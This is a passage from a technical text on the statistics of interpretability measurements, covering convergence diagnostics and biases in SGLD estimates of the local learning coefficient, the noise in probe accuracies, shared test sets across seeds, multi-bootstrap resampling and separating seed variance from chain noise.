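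For each of the 288 combinations of component and input set, they ran four chains from independent random starting points, discarded 256 steps and retained 512. They required an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS of at least 400 for each of the mean, the bulk of the distribution and its tails. An ESS of 400 makes the standard error of the average 5% of the standard deviation of a single draw. When a combination failed, they continued the same chains until the number of retained steps had doubled. The decision to extend depended only on the diagnostics, so they could not stop because an estimate looked favourable. All 288 combinations eventually passed.

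The resulting errors are small. When the eight attention heads of the first layer were varied together, the estimate at the final checkpoint was 3.899 ± 0.016 on synthetic strings and 0.910 ± 0.003 on natural text. Ji and colleagues state that these errors are conditional on the checkpoint and the fixed inputs. This matters most for the natural text, where they scored predictions at only 177 positions. Another 177 positions would give a different estimate, and the difference could be much larger than 0.003.

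In a further experiment in the same study, Ji and colleagues sampled seven components at six checkpoints over a wide range of temperatures and distances, again with four chains and a Metropolis rule but with 1,024 retained draws per chain. They sampled each case twice, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation. Both versions passed the R-hat and ESS limits for the loss in only 405 of 630 cases. Many of the failures came at the highest values of $\tau$, where the steepest directions force a small step and all the others then move very slowly. For small steps, the autocorrelation time $A$ is about $2/(\eta k)$. If the steepest direction has $\eta k = 1$, a direction 10,000 times less steep has an autocorrelation time of about 20,000 steps.

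Ji and colleagues also changed the sampler's settings for 18 components, and the results separate two effects that people often call "sensitivity to hyperparameters". Changing the size of the proposed moves, which affects only how efficiently the chain explores, left the median estimate within half a percent of its original value. All 36 differences were within three standard errors, by a conservative calculation. Halving the radius within which the sampler holds the weights cut the estimates to about a quarter, and halving the temperature $\tau$ cut them to about half. These two settings change the chain's target distribution, so the new numbers are valid estimates of a different quantity. Radius and temperature are therefore part of the metric's definition, and their effect should not go into the error bar. The components' ranking hardly changed in any of these tests, with correlations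 of 0.975 or higher.

### Drift that agreeing chains share

The other campaign used SGLD and was much broader. It produced 49,588 estimates, covering every component, every layer and the full model at all 154 checkpoints on two bracket tasks, which left little computation for each one. Ji and colleagues ran two chains per estimate, each with a nominal burn-in of 100 to 150 steps followed by 60 recorded draws. The main estimates average over all the steps, including the burn-in.

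The loss was still rising when sampling ended. The average loss was higher in the second half of the 60 draws than in the first in 90.5% of 20,654 cases, where each case is one component at one checkpoint. If the chains had settled, this figure should be near 50%. The median rise was 0.128, or 0.23 on the LLC scale.

This follows from the settings. For a single attention head, the step size $\eta$ was $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and the localisation strength $\gamma$ was 0.012. In a direction where the loss has little effect, only the localisation term pulls the weights back, and the squared displacement takes about $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to level off. That is more than three million steps, but these chains had only 160. Until it levels off, the squared displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk.

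An estimate from an unsettled chain depends on which steps the researcher averages. Ji and colleagues compared the average over all steps with the average over the last 60 draws. Among estimates above 0.1, the later average was larger by a median factor of 1.89. A rough calculation suggests that drift alone would produce about this factor. If the loss rises with the square of the displacement, it grows linearly along the chain, and the average over steps 100 to 160 is 1.6 times the average over steps 0 to 160. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the ratio is 2.0.

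Chain noise would raise some ratios and lower others, so it could hardly explain a factor that large in the median over thousands of estimates. A standard error computed from the two chains would not show the drift, because both chains drift upward at nearly the same rate.

The ranking of the components was almost the same in both windows, with a median correlation of 0.994, which is good evidence that the choice of window doesn't matter for claims about which component scores higher. The correlation is weaker evidence about noise because the last 60 draws are part of the longer average. Both rankings contain much of the same chain noise, and rankings from two separate chains could correlate less. Ji and colleagues therefore describe these numbers as responses to a sampling process of fixed length rather than as averages over the intended distribution. Under that description, the number of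 steps is part of the metric's definition, as the radius is.

### Step-size bias

Chains that have settled can still settle at the wrong level. In the running example the squared displacement levels off at $\eta/(1 - a^2)$, and substituting $a = 1 - \eta k/2$ turns this into

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - \eta k/4}.$$

The intended distribution has a variance of $1/k$. The second factor comes from the finite step size and inflates the LLC estimate in the same proportion. With $\eta k = 0.05$, the estimate settles around 506 instead of 500. With four chains, the standard error is above 2, so the difference of 6 could be mistaken for sampling noise.

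Smaller steps reduce the bias but make the draws more alike, so the chain needs more of them:

| $\eta k$ | Level at which the chains settle (true LLC 500) | Autocorrelation time | Draws needed for an ESS of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 501 | 200 | 79,800 |
| 0.05 | 506 | 39.5 | 15,800 |
| 0.2 | 526 | 9.5 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 667 | 1.7 | 670 |

The last row would pass every diagnostic described so far, even though its estimate is a third too high. Its chains settle within a few steps, mix quickly, agree with one another and have a large ESS.

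This bias can be detected by halving the step size and repeating the measurement with chains twice as long. In the example, the level falls from 506.3 to 503.1. For small steps the bias is proportional to the step size, so the remaining bias should equal the drop, and subtracting the drop again gives about 500. With chains as noisy as those above, it takes sixteen chains at each step size to reduce the standard error of this 3.2 difference to 1.6. Real SGLD also adds minibatch noise to the gradients, which creates a further bias that this calculation leaves out.

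### Escapes

The estimator is meant to measure the loss close to the checkpoint, but R-hat and the ESS don't measure whether the chain stayed there. Ji and colleagues checked this directly, using the settings of their large sweep on the same 24 cases they used to test the standard library's settings. The chains ended at a median distance from the checkpoint of 4.8 times the typical size of the weights. None of the 48 chains stayed in the region where the network's predictions were nearly unchanged.

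They then repeated the chains with the same random pushes but without the loss gradient, so the data had no influence on the path. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss was 1.38 before sampling, and it averaged 10.56 along the SGLD chains and 11.59 along the chains without the gradient. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83. The SGLD chains were close to a pure random walk, and the networks they sampled predicted little better than uniform guessing on average.

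Such chains can agree closely with each other. The squared distance that a random walk covers over $d$ weights has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$. One attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million weights, so two independent walks cover the same squared distance to within about 0.1%. The walks end in different places, but at nearly the same distance from the checkpoint and probably at a similar loss. In very large networks, close agreement between chains is therefore weak evidence that they sampled the right region. A better check is to record how far each chain moved and how much the network's predictions changed along the way.

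Chains can also leave by going downhill. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but researchers who follow it through training apply the estimator to checkpoints that are still improving. Hoogland and colleagues do so deliberately and report stable estimates as long as the localisation is strong enough. With weak localisation, a chain slides toward lower loss and scatters around the minimum instead of the checkpoint. For one quadratic direction with $\gamma = 0$, the settled estimate is

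$$\frac12 - n\beta\,\big(L_n(w^*) - L_{\min}\big),$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the loss at the bottom. The multiplier $n\beta$ is often in the hundreds or thousands, so even a slightly unfinished checkpoint can produce a negative estimate on which all the chains agree.

The most extreme escapes end in numerical overflow. If the loss rises as $w^4$ in some direction, the gradient is $4w^3$, so one SGLD step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 2\eta n\beta w^2$, ignoring the random noise. Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\eta n\beta)$, this factor is below −1. The chain then overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, and the next step takes it farther still. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD exclude losses whose gradients grow this fast, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer have such losses.

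Overflow is at least easy to notice, but dropping the failed chains and averaging the rest tends to give an estimate that is too low and a scatter that is too small, because the surviving chains are the ones that happened to stay in the low region. Any estimate that omits failed chains should be reported with the share that failed. A substantial share is a reason to reduce the step size and start again.

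### What shared minibatches do to agreement

The scatter between chains measures only the randomness that differs between them. In their large SGLD sweep, Ji and colleagues used the same sequence of minibatches for both chains of each estimate, so only the injected noise differed.

To see what that can do, write the error of one chain's average as $m + g$, where $m$ comes from the minibatches and $g$ from the pushes, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$. If every chain draws its own minibatches, the average of $C$ chains has variance $(\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_g^2)/C$, and the scatter between chains estimates it correctly. If the chains share their minibatches, $m$ is the same for all of them. It drops out of every difference between chains but stays in the average, whose variance is

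$$\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{C}.$$

Suppose the noise shared by all chains has standard deviation $\sigma_m = 3$, and the noise independent to each chain has standard deviation $\sigma_g = 4$. With two chains, the standard error estimated from the scatter between chains is about 2.8, while the true value is 4.1. With sixteen chains, the estimate is 1.0 and the true value is 3.2. Adding chains makes the understatement worse because averaging over them doesn't reduce the shared noise. R-hat doesn't detect the shared noise either.

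Sharing minibatches probably did little damage in this sweep. The chains cycled through the same 16 batches of eight strings, 128 strings in all. The 160 steps for a head or a feed-forward block make exactly ten passes, so every string has equal weight in the average over all steps. The last 60 draws make 3.75 passes, so their average weights the strings slightly unequally. The minibatch gradients could also affect each chain's path, but at these settings the gradient part of a typical step was about 100,000 times smaller than the random push. Sharing minibatches could matter much more in a sampler that stays near the checkpoint, where the gradient has a real influence.

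Sharing random numbers can help when comparing two checkpoints, because errors shared by both estimates cancel in the difference. For an error bar on a single checkpoint, each chain needs its own random pushes and minibatches.

### Tests against known answers

Showing that the estimate is right requires a second method or a network whose LLC is known, because checks within a set of chains cannot show it.

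*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) checks its estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways. It first compares SGLD with a Metropolis-corrected sampler on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, which suggests that minibatch gradients and finite steps added little error, although only for a tiny network at one step size. It also estimates the LLC of randomly generated deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and finds close agreement with theory. The theoretical value is the lowest LLC among all the weight settings that fit the data perfectly, while the estimate is for one such setting chosen at random. A small gap between the two could therefore be a real difference or a sampling error.

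Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from weight settings whose LLC they could calculate exactly, then varied the step size of each sampler. All five samplers had some step size at which the average error was close to zero, so quoting the best result for each would have made them look equally good. But the range of good step sizes was wider for the two adaptive samplers, which adjust the step separately for each weight. For plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at the same step sizes where the average error was near zero.

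The benchmark also measures how often a sampler puts two networks in the right order, which matters more than absolute accuracy for following changes during training. The adaptive samplers did better on this measure too, over a wider range of step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran only one chain for each estimate so that they could use the computation to test more networks. Their standard deviations therefore combine chain noise with differences in bias between networks, and don't estimate the noise at one checkpoint.

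A step size that works on deep linear networks may not carry over to a transformer. When Hitchcock and Hoogland moved to a small language model with no known LLC, they could compare the samplers only by how stable and consistent the estimates were. When the step size was too large, one of the adaptive samplers, which borrows its scaling from the RMSProp training method, returned non-numerical values, so the failure was easy to notice. Plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no obvious warning. Even without a benchmark, an estimate that is negative or above half the number of weights must be wrong, however small its error bar.

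## Measuring the noise of a probe accuracy within one run

Measuring a probe accuracy involves no random walk, so it has no burn-in, autocorrelation or escapes. Its noise comes from the choice of test examples, the choice of examples used to fit the probe, and the random choices made during fitting. Each source has a repeat that isolates it:

| Source of noise | Draw again | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
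| Test set | All test sequences | Network and fitted probe |
| Fitting sample | All fitting sequences | Network, test set and the probe's own seed |
| Probe initialisation | The probe's starting weights and the order of its fitting examples | Network and both sets of sequences |

The unit in the first two rows is a whole sequence of tokens (the words or word pieces a language model reads), because a probe usually makes predictions at many positions in a sequence, and those predictions tend to be right or wrong together.

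### The test set and its sequences

The noise from the test set can be calculated without any repeat. A prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a probe with accuracy $p$ has a score variance of $p(1-p)$. An accuracy of 0.80 on 2,000 independent examples therefore has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} = 0.0089,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. This is the binomial standard error.

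Now suppose the 2,000 examples are 100 sequences with 20 positions each, and the scores at two positions of the same sequence have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$. The variance of the accuracy grows by the same factor as for chains pooled across runs, with $m$ positions per sequence in place of $C$ chains per run:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9.$$

The standard error rises to 1.5 points, as if there were only 690 independent examples.

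Using more positions from the same sequences barely reduces the standard error. It is still 1.3 points with 200 positions from each of the 100 sequences, if the correlation stays the same, but falls to 0.5 points with 1,000 sequences of 20 positions each.

Estimating the standard error doesn't require estimating $\rho$. If the sequences have equal length, the standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the 100 per-sequence accuracies divided by 10. For unequal lengths, a bootstrap over sequences works better. It draws 100 sequences with replacement from the original 100, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the recomputed accuracies estimates the standard error. Ji and colleagues resampled whole bracket strings this way to put intervals on the effect of removing directions from Pythia-1B's activations.

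### The fitting sample and the starting weights

Refitting the probe on fresh sequences, the same number each time, and scoring every fit on the same test set shows how much noise comes from the fitting sample. If the refits' accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the test set contributes the 1.5 points above, a single fit has a total standard error of $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.9$ points. Averaging ten refits reduces this only to about 1.55 points, because all ten share the test set's error.

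Fresh sequences are sometimes too scarce for this. Refitting on overlapping subsets of one pool understates the noise because the subsets share many sequences. Bootstrapping the fitting set leaves only about 63% of the distinct sequences in each resample, so the refitted probes tend to be less accurate than the original. With any method, the fitting set and the test set should not contain positions from the same sequence.

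The starting weights matter much less for a linear probe. The usual loss, with a small penalty on large weights, is convex and has a single minimum, so fits from different starting weights reach the same probe if they run to convergence, but fits stopped early still depend on where they started. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeatedly trained a linear classifier of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and found almost no variation in test accuracy.

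Training a probe with a hidden layer can produce many different final weights, so the probe needs to be trained several times on the same network. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds. For a test of gender bias, they fixed each network's weights and trained five small two-layer classifiers on its activations, changing only the classifier's starting weights and data order. Some of the variation in the bias score came from training the classifier, but much of it came from the network's seed.

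### When all runs share a test set

Each chain belongs to one checkpoint, so chains are nested in runs. Test examples are usually crossed with runs, because researchers normally score every run's probe on the same examples. As a result, the measurement errors of different runs are not independent.

Let $x_{si}$ be 1 if run $s$'s probe is right on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and write

$$x_{si} = \mu + a_s + d_i + g_{si}.$$

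Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy over all runs and examples, and $a_s$ is run $s$'s advantage over the average run on the whole population of examples. With one fit per run, $a_s$ also includes the random variation from that fit. The term $d_i$ is how easy example $i$ is for the average run. The remainder, $g_{si}$, is the seed-by-example interaction, which is positive when run $s$ does better on example $i$ than expected from the run's overall accuracy and the example's ease.

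*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) traces some seed-to-seed noise to this kind of variation. Across eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the noise was concentrated in three multiple-choice benchmarks. By design, the model scores the wrong answers in these benchmarks close to the right one, so small differences between seeds change which answer scores highest.

With $S$ runs and $n$ independent examples, the grand mean has variance

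$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{Sn}.$$

The middle term doesn't shrink as we add runs, because if the shared test set happens to be easy, every run's score is too high. Using a separate test set for each run would divide this term by $S$ as well, but it would make the runs harder to compare.

On a shared test set, the difference between two runs is

$$\bar x_1 - \bar x_2 = a_1 - a_2 + \bar g_1 - \bar g_2,$$

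where the bars denote averages over examples. Both $\mu$ and the ease of the examples cancel, while the interaction stays. For the same reason, the expected variance between run scores on a shared test set is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_g^2/n$, without any contribution from $\sigma_d^2$.

Suppose two probes are each right on 80% of the same 2,000 independent examples. Both are right on 74%, both are wrong on 14%, and each is the only one right on 6%. The standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.12/2000}$, or 0.77 percentage points. With separate test sets of the same size, it would be 1.26 percentage points. These percentages correspond to $\sigma_d^2 = 0.10$ and $\sigma_g^2 = 0.06$ if the networks are equally good.

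The interaction alone would give the scores of five equally good networks a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.24 points for their mean. For accuracy on new examples, the correct standard error is 0.75 points, three times as large, because the scatter between runs leaves out the error that all five share. The 0.24 figure is correct only for average accuracy on these 2,000 examples.

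Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use a similar decomposition, with an effect for each test sentence and one for each training setting. Their residual includes the interaction between the two, along with any other unexplained noise. Their reliability coefficient has the variance between sentences in the numerator, so a high value means that sentences differ consistently in difficulty. Measuring how well a test set separates good runs from bad ones would require the variance between runs in the numerator instead.

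### How much of the spread is real

Jordan measured how much of the spread between runs on a shared test set comes from the interaction. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the training data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs, and some runs exceeded 95%.

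Jordan split the test images into two halves to see whether the lucky runs were better networks. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average.

A formula in the same paper estimates the real variance between runs from a single test set. In the notation used here, with $A_s$ for run $s$'s test accuracy and $v_i$ for the variance of $x_{si}$ across runs, it is

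$$\hat\sigma_s^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left[\operatorname{Var}_s(A_s) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right].$$

The subtracted term is the variance $A_s$ would have if runs made errors independently on each example. Subtracting it leaves the average covariance, across runs, between the scores on two different examples. A network that is really better tends to do better on many examples, which makes this covariance positive. If runs differ only in which examples they get wrong, the covariance averages zero.

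The estimate is unbiased if the test examples are independent. For CIFAR-10 after 64 passes, it gave a standard deviation of 0.033 points on the underlying distribution of images, compared with 0.149 on the test set, so the variance on the distribution was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. After four passes the two standard deviations were 0.52 and 0.56, so runs stopped that early did differ in quality.

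A spread in accuracy across seeds on one test set is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ in underlying accuracy. If seed B's probe beats seed A's by half a point on the same 2,000 examples, the order could easily reverse on the next 2,000. Keeping the best of many seeds mostly selects the network that happened to suit this test set. Two runs can still disagree often on individual examples while having the same overall accuracy.

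The average accuracy is still imprecise, even though the real spread between runs is small. The binomial standard error for 94.42% on 10,000 images is 0.23 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs because it includes variation in how easy the examples are. Subtracting the interaction's share of the variance leaves an error of about 0.18 points shared by all 60,000 runs.

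The formula applies to probes if each run's probe is scored on the same examples. In the 2,000-example case, the subtracted term is about $0.06/2000$, so an observed standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs would imply a real one of about 0.58 points. If the positions come in sequences, each sequence's accuracy should replace $x_{si}$, since the derivation doesn't require scores to be 0 or 1.

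With five runs the estimate is very rough, and it can come out negative. For tasks with two categories, Jordan derives a formula that needs only one run. It assumes that the runs are jointly calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the images that 70% of runs label as cats are cats. When the real differences between runs are small, the variance between their test scores is about the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. This closely matched the observed spread in 511 two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10. A probe with a 20% error rate on 2,000 examples would have an expected standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points.

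Calibration also implies that two runs disagree on as many examples as each gets wrong. The two probes above disagree on 12% of examples, but each gets 20% wrong, so the shortcut would overstate their spread.

### Where the CIFAR-10 result holds

Jordan found nearly the same result for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 points on the distribution it was drawn from. But on three collections of sketches, artistic renderings and unusually posed objects, the estimated real standard deviations were between 0.18 and 0.26 points. Networks with almost equal accuracy on images like their training data can therefore differ measurably on other kinds of images. The same could happen with a probe tested on a different kind of text from its network's training data.

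The result also depends on whether training is stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's standard deviation across runs was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on the distribution. The larger model's was 2.24 on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on the distribution, so some of its seeds produced better networks than others.

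Under this model, if the examples are independent, the interaction can't make the standard deviation between runs larger than the binomial standard error. A larger spread must include real differences between runs, unless there are so few runs that it could be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, every run used the same benchmark and the answers were deterministic. The spread between training runs was about twice the sampling error, so the interaction could explain at most a quarter of the variance.

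Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test for a different metric, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change alters the network's answer. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten on images of frost on Mars, and checked each on 100 inputs. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for the frost images.

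For the digits, the standard deviation between networks reached 28.9 points. With 100 inputs, the binomial standard error is at most 5 points, so most of that spread must be real. Le and Cao also doubt that the choice of test inputs explains the variation on the frost images, but the evidence is weaker. At five of the six perturbation sizes, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not far above this 5-point maximum. A correlation of 0.31 across ten networks is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

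*The FID Lottery* (2026), which studies a score for image generators, also finds that real differences between runs dominate. Retraining the generator moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same generator.

The closest evidence on probes comes from the classifiers that Sellam and colleagues trained on BERT's activations. Their accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2% on 720 test sentences. If the sentences were independent, the binomial standard error would be 1.8 points. If the 1.2 is the standard deviation between runs, the interaction between seeds and sentences could explain all of it. But the bias score, computed from the same sentences, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the training seed, so networks with similar accuracies can still differ on other measurements.

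Varying fewer random choices would not reliably reduce the spread. Jordan found that after 64 passes, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all the random choices did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the loss of a 300-million-weight language model, with five runs per condition. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracies of 1.3-billion-weight models varied substantially between seeds even with the data order fixed, although that comparison alone doesn't separate real differences from the interaction.

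### Resampling seeds and examples together

An error bar for the average accuracy of a training procedure on new examples has to account for variation from sampling both the runs and the test set they share. The multi-bootstrap, developed by Sellam and colleagues, does this by resampling a table of scores with $n$ rows, one per example, and $S$ columns, one per run. Each resample draws $S$ columns with replacement and, separately, $n$ rows with replacement, then averages the scores where the chosen rows and columns meet. The standard error is the standard deviation of these averages over about 1,000 resamples.

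Each drawn example counts toward the average for every drawn run, so an easy example drawn twice raises all of their scores, just as an easy test set would. Drawing separate examples for each run would remove this shared variation and understate the error. If the examples are positions within sequences, each drawn row should be a whole sequence.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. The first continued training the 25 existing networks on this text, and the second trained 25 new networks on it from scratch. The bias score, calculated over 60 occupations, was 0.256 for the first and 0.192 for the second. Their p-value was the share of resamples in which the difference changed sign. It was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132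 when they resampled both. The apparently strong result from resampling only the seeds therefore depended on treating the 60 occupations as the whole population.

Their proof that the method works assumes the numbers of seeds and examples both grow large. With five runs, the bootstrap understates the contribution of $\sigma_s^2$ by about a fifth because it measures deviations from the five runs' own mean. It also overstates the interaction's contribution by a factor that approaches three in large tables, because it resamples that noise through both the rows and the columns. For the five equally good networks above, two-way resampling would give about 0.81 points on average, close to the correct 0.75.

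The noise from fitting has to be handled separately. If each run has several probe fits, Sellam and colleagues' rule for nested repeats is to average them within the run in every resample. Averaging doesn't help if all the runs' probes use the same fitting texts, because the fitting sample is then a second shared factor, and an unlucky choice of texts can lower every probe's accuracy. Resampling the test scores can't reveal that error, so measuring it requires fitting probes on new texts.

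### Reading 0.794 ± 0.012

Ji and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.794 ± 0.012 for a probe on Pythia-1B. The probe uses the activations at layer 5 as the model processes a string of nested brackets to predict the type of the outermost open bracket. They fitted the probe once, on 128 strings, and tested it on three new batches of 128 strings each. The 0.012 is the sample standard deviation of the three batch accuracies.

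The standard deviation of 0.012 describes how much this one probe's accuracy on this one network varies between batches. The standard error of the three-batch mean is $0.012/\sqrt{3} = 0.007$. The t-distribution multiplier for three values is 4.30, so the 95% interval is 0.794 ± 0.030, which is wider than the printed bar.

The three batches contain 7,605 scored positions, or about 2,535 each. If the positions were independent, the binomial standard deviation between batches would be 0.008. The observed value is 0.012, which is 1.5 times as large. This would happen if errors cluster within strings, but three batches are too few to show that they do. In the same table, the scatter for the next three open brackets is also larger than the binomial value, by factors of 1.4 to 1.8. That makes clustering more plausible, although all four results come from the same strings and so aren't independent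 evidence.

The same fitted probe scored all three batches, so the error bar leaves out the noise from the fitting sample. This noise could be considerable, because the 128 fitting strings probably supply about 2,500 positions, hardly more than the 2,048 activation values the probe reads at each position. Refitting the probe on several other sets of 128 strings would measure this noise. The probe's starting weights are a smaller concern, because the probe is linear and Ji and colleagues report that the fit converged. The bar also can't include seed variance, since there is only one trained network.

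Ji and colleagues also scored the probe after removing randomly chosen directions from the activity of five early layers, and got an accuracy of 0.792 ± 0.013. Comparing the two error bars would be misleading, because both accuracies come from the same strings, so the strings' general difficulty cancels in the difference. The error of that 0.002 difference depends on how much the difference varies from string to string, and could be much smaller than either bar.

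## Separating the two variances with chains nested in seeds

The five run means in the table of LLC estimates (40, 46, 43, 49 and 42) have a standard deviation of 3.5. That figure overstates how much the trained networks differ. Each mean averages only four noisy chains, so the means would differ somewhat even if all five networks had the same noise-free value. Because every run has several independent chains, we can estimate the noise from the table and subtract it.

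### Subtracting the chain noise

The variance of a run's mean over $C$ chains includes both the seed variance and the chain noise that averaging leaves. The sample variance of the run means, $V$, therefore has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C}.$$

The scatter within each run gives $\sigma_w^2$. The squared deviations of the chains from their own run's mean add up to 52, 40, 44, 54 and 50 for seeds A to E, or 240 in all. Each run uses up one degree of freedom on its own mean, which leaves $5 \times 3 = 15$. The estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ is $240/15 = 16$, so a single chain has a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting a quarter of 16 from the variance of the run means gives

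$$\hat\sigma_s^2 = V - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{C} = 12.5 - \frac{16}{4} = 8.5.$$

The estimated standard deviation between networks is $\sqrt{8.5} = 2.9$, compared with 3.5 before the subtraction. The standard error of the grand mean still uses the unsubtracted variance of 12.5.

Textbooks present the same calculation as a one-way analysis of variance, where the between-run mean square is $C$ times the variance of the run means.

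| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between runs | 200 | 4 | 50 | $\sigma_w^2 + 4\sigma_s^2$ |
| Within runs | 240 | 15 | 16 | $\sigma_w^2$ |

The difference between the mean squares, divided by 4, is again 8.5. Their ratio is $F = 50/16 = 3.1$. If the networks all had the same noise-free value and the errors were normal, $F$ would exceed 3.06 in 5% of studies. The evidence that these five networks differ is therefore only just significant at the 5% level. The two variance estimates are unbiased without normality, but the F test and the intervals below assume it.

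The analysis treats chain 1 of seed A and chain 1 of seed B as unrelated, which is right only if every run has its own sampler seeds.

### Reliability

The reliability of a run's score is the share of the variance between scores that comes from real differences between runs:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2/C}.$$

Seed-to-seed variation accounts for a fraction $8.5/12.5 = 0.68$ of the variance of a four-chain mean, which also equals $1 - 1/F$. The fraction is $8.5/24.5 = 0.35$ for a single chain and would be about 0.89 for a sixteen-chain mean.

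Reliability is also the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same runs. We can check this with Reveron-Fonseca's repeated evaluations of trained game-playing agents. In a single evaluation of final success, measurement noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory and 37% for agents without one, which implies reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.63. The observed correlations between two re-evaluations were 0.81 and 0.70.

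Low reliability weakens correlations across runs. Noise in the LLC estimates multiplies the expected correlation between LLC and test loss by about $\sqrt{R}$. With $R = 0.68$, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.82, even if test loss were measured without noise.

We can also use reliability to judge how far to trust an unusual run. Seed D's mean is 5 above the grand mean, but part of that excess is probably chain noise. The best linear prediction of its noise-free value keeps only 68% of the excess, which gives $44 + 0.68 \times 5 = 47.4$. The same adjustment, called shrinkage, moves seed A from 40 to 41.3.

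### Negative estimates

The subtraction can give a negative estimate. If the five run means had been 43, 45, 44, 45 and 43, with the same chain noise, their variance would be 1 and the estimate would be $1 - 4 = -3$. A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate is the difference between two noisy quantities and must sometimes fall below zero to be right on average.

Negative estimates are common in small studies. With five runs, four chains each and normal errors, 56% of studies would produce one if the networks did not differ at all. If the true $\sigma_s^2$ were 8.5 and $\sigma_w^2$ were 16, 14% of studies still would. A negative estimate from five runs is therefore weak evidence that the seed makes no difference. A strongly negative one can also be a sign that chains in the same run differ more than chains in different runs, for example because some chains diverged.

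Many analyses replace negative estimates with zero, as Reveron-Fonseca does. This is sensible for a single reported value, but it biases the estimator upward. With no seed variance and $\sigma_w^2 = 16$, the truncated estimate would average 1.2 rather than 0. The bias matters most when someone averages the estimates over many checkpoints or model components, because averaging doesn't remove it. Such an average should use the untruncated values.

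Cai (2026) applies a similar subtraction within a single chain in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. In the example of 1,000 quadratic directions, the variance of the scaled loss between draws is about 500, the same as the LLC, so this variance gives another way to estimate the LLC without the checkpoint's own loss. When the loss is computed on minibatches, however, the variance also includes minibatch noise. Cai therefore evaluates the loss on several fresh minibatches at each visited point, estimates the noise from how much those losses vary, and subtracts it from the variance. The visited points correspond to runs and the minibatches to chains.

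The subtraction changed the conclusion in Cai's experiments on five small networks trained on handwritten digits. At the 40th pass through the data, the correction was 77.5% of the raw variance. In all five networks, the corrected measure fell and then rose during training, while the raw variance fell between passes 40 and 100. Cai treats the untruncated value as the estimator and truncation as optional, noting that truncation biases the result upward.

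### How little five runs determine

With five runs and normal errors, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the run means extends from 0.60 to 2.87 times its estimate. In the example, the estimate is 3.5 and the interval is 2.1 to 10.2. The two factors depend only on the number of runs, so adding chains doesn't change them. With 30 runs they would be 0.80 and 1.34.

The interval for $\sigma_s$ itself is wider in relative terms because of the subtraction. The observed $F$ divided by the true ratio of the two expected mean squares follows an F distribution and lies between 0.116 and 3.80 in 95% of studies. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from $3.125/3.80 = 0.82$ to $3.125/0.116 = 27$. A ratio below 1 would imply a negative variance, so the lower limit for $\sigma_s$ is 0, and the upper limit is about 10. The interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.96.

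The lower limit is 0 even though the F test was significant at 5%, because the test puts all 5% in the upper tail while the interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. The disagreement is minor, and the result is better described as borderline.

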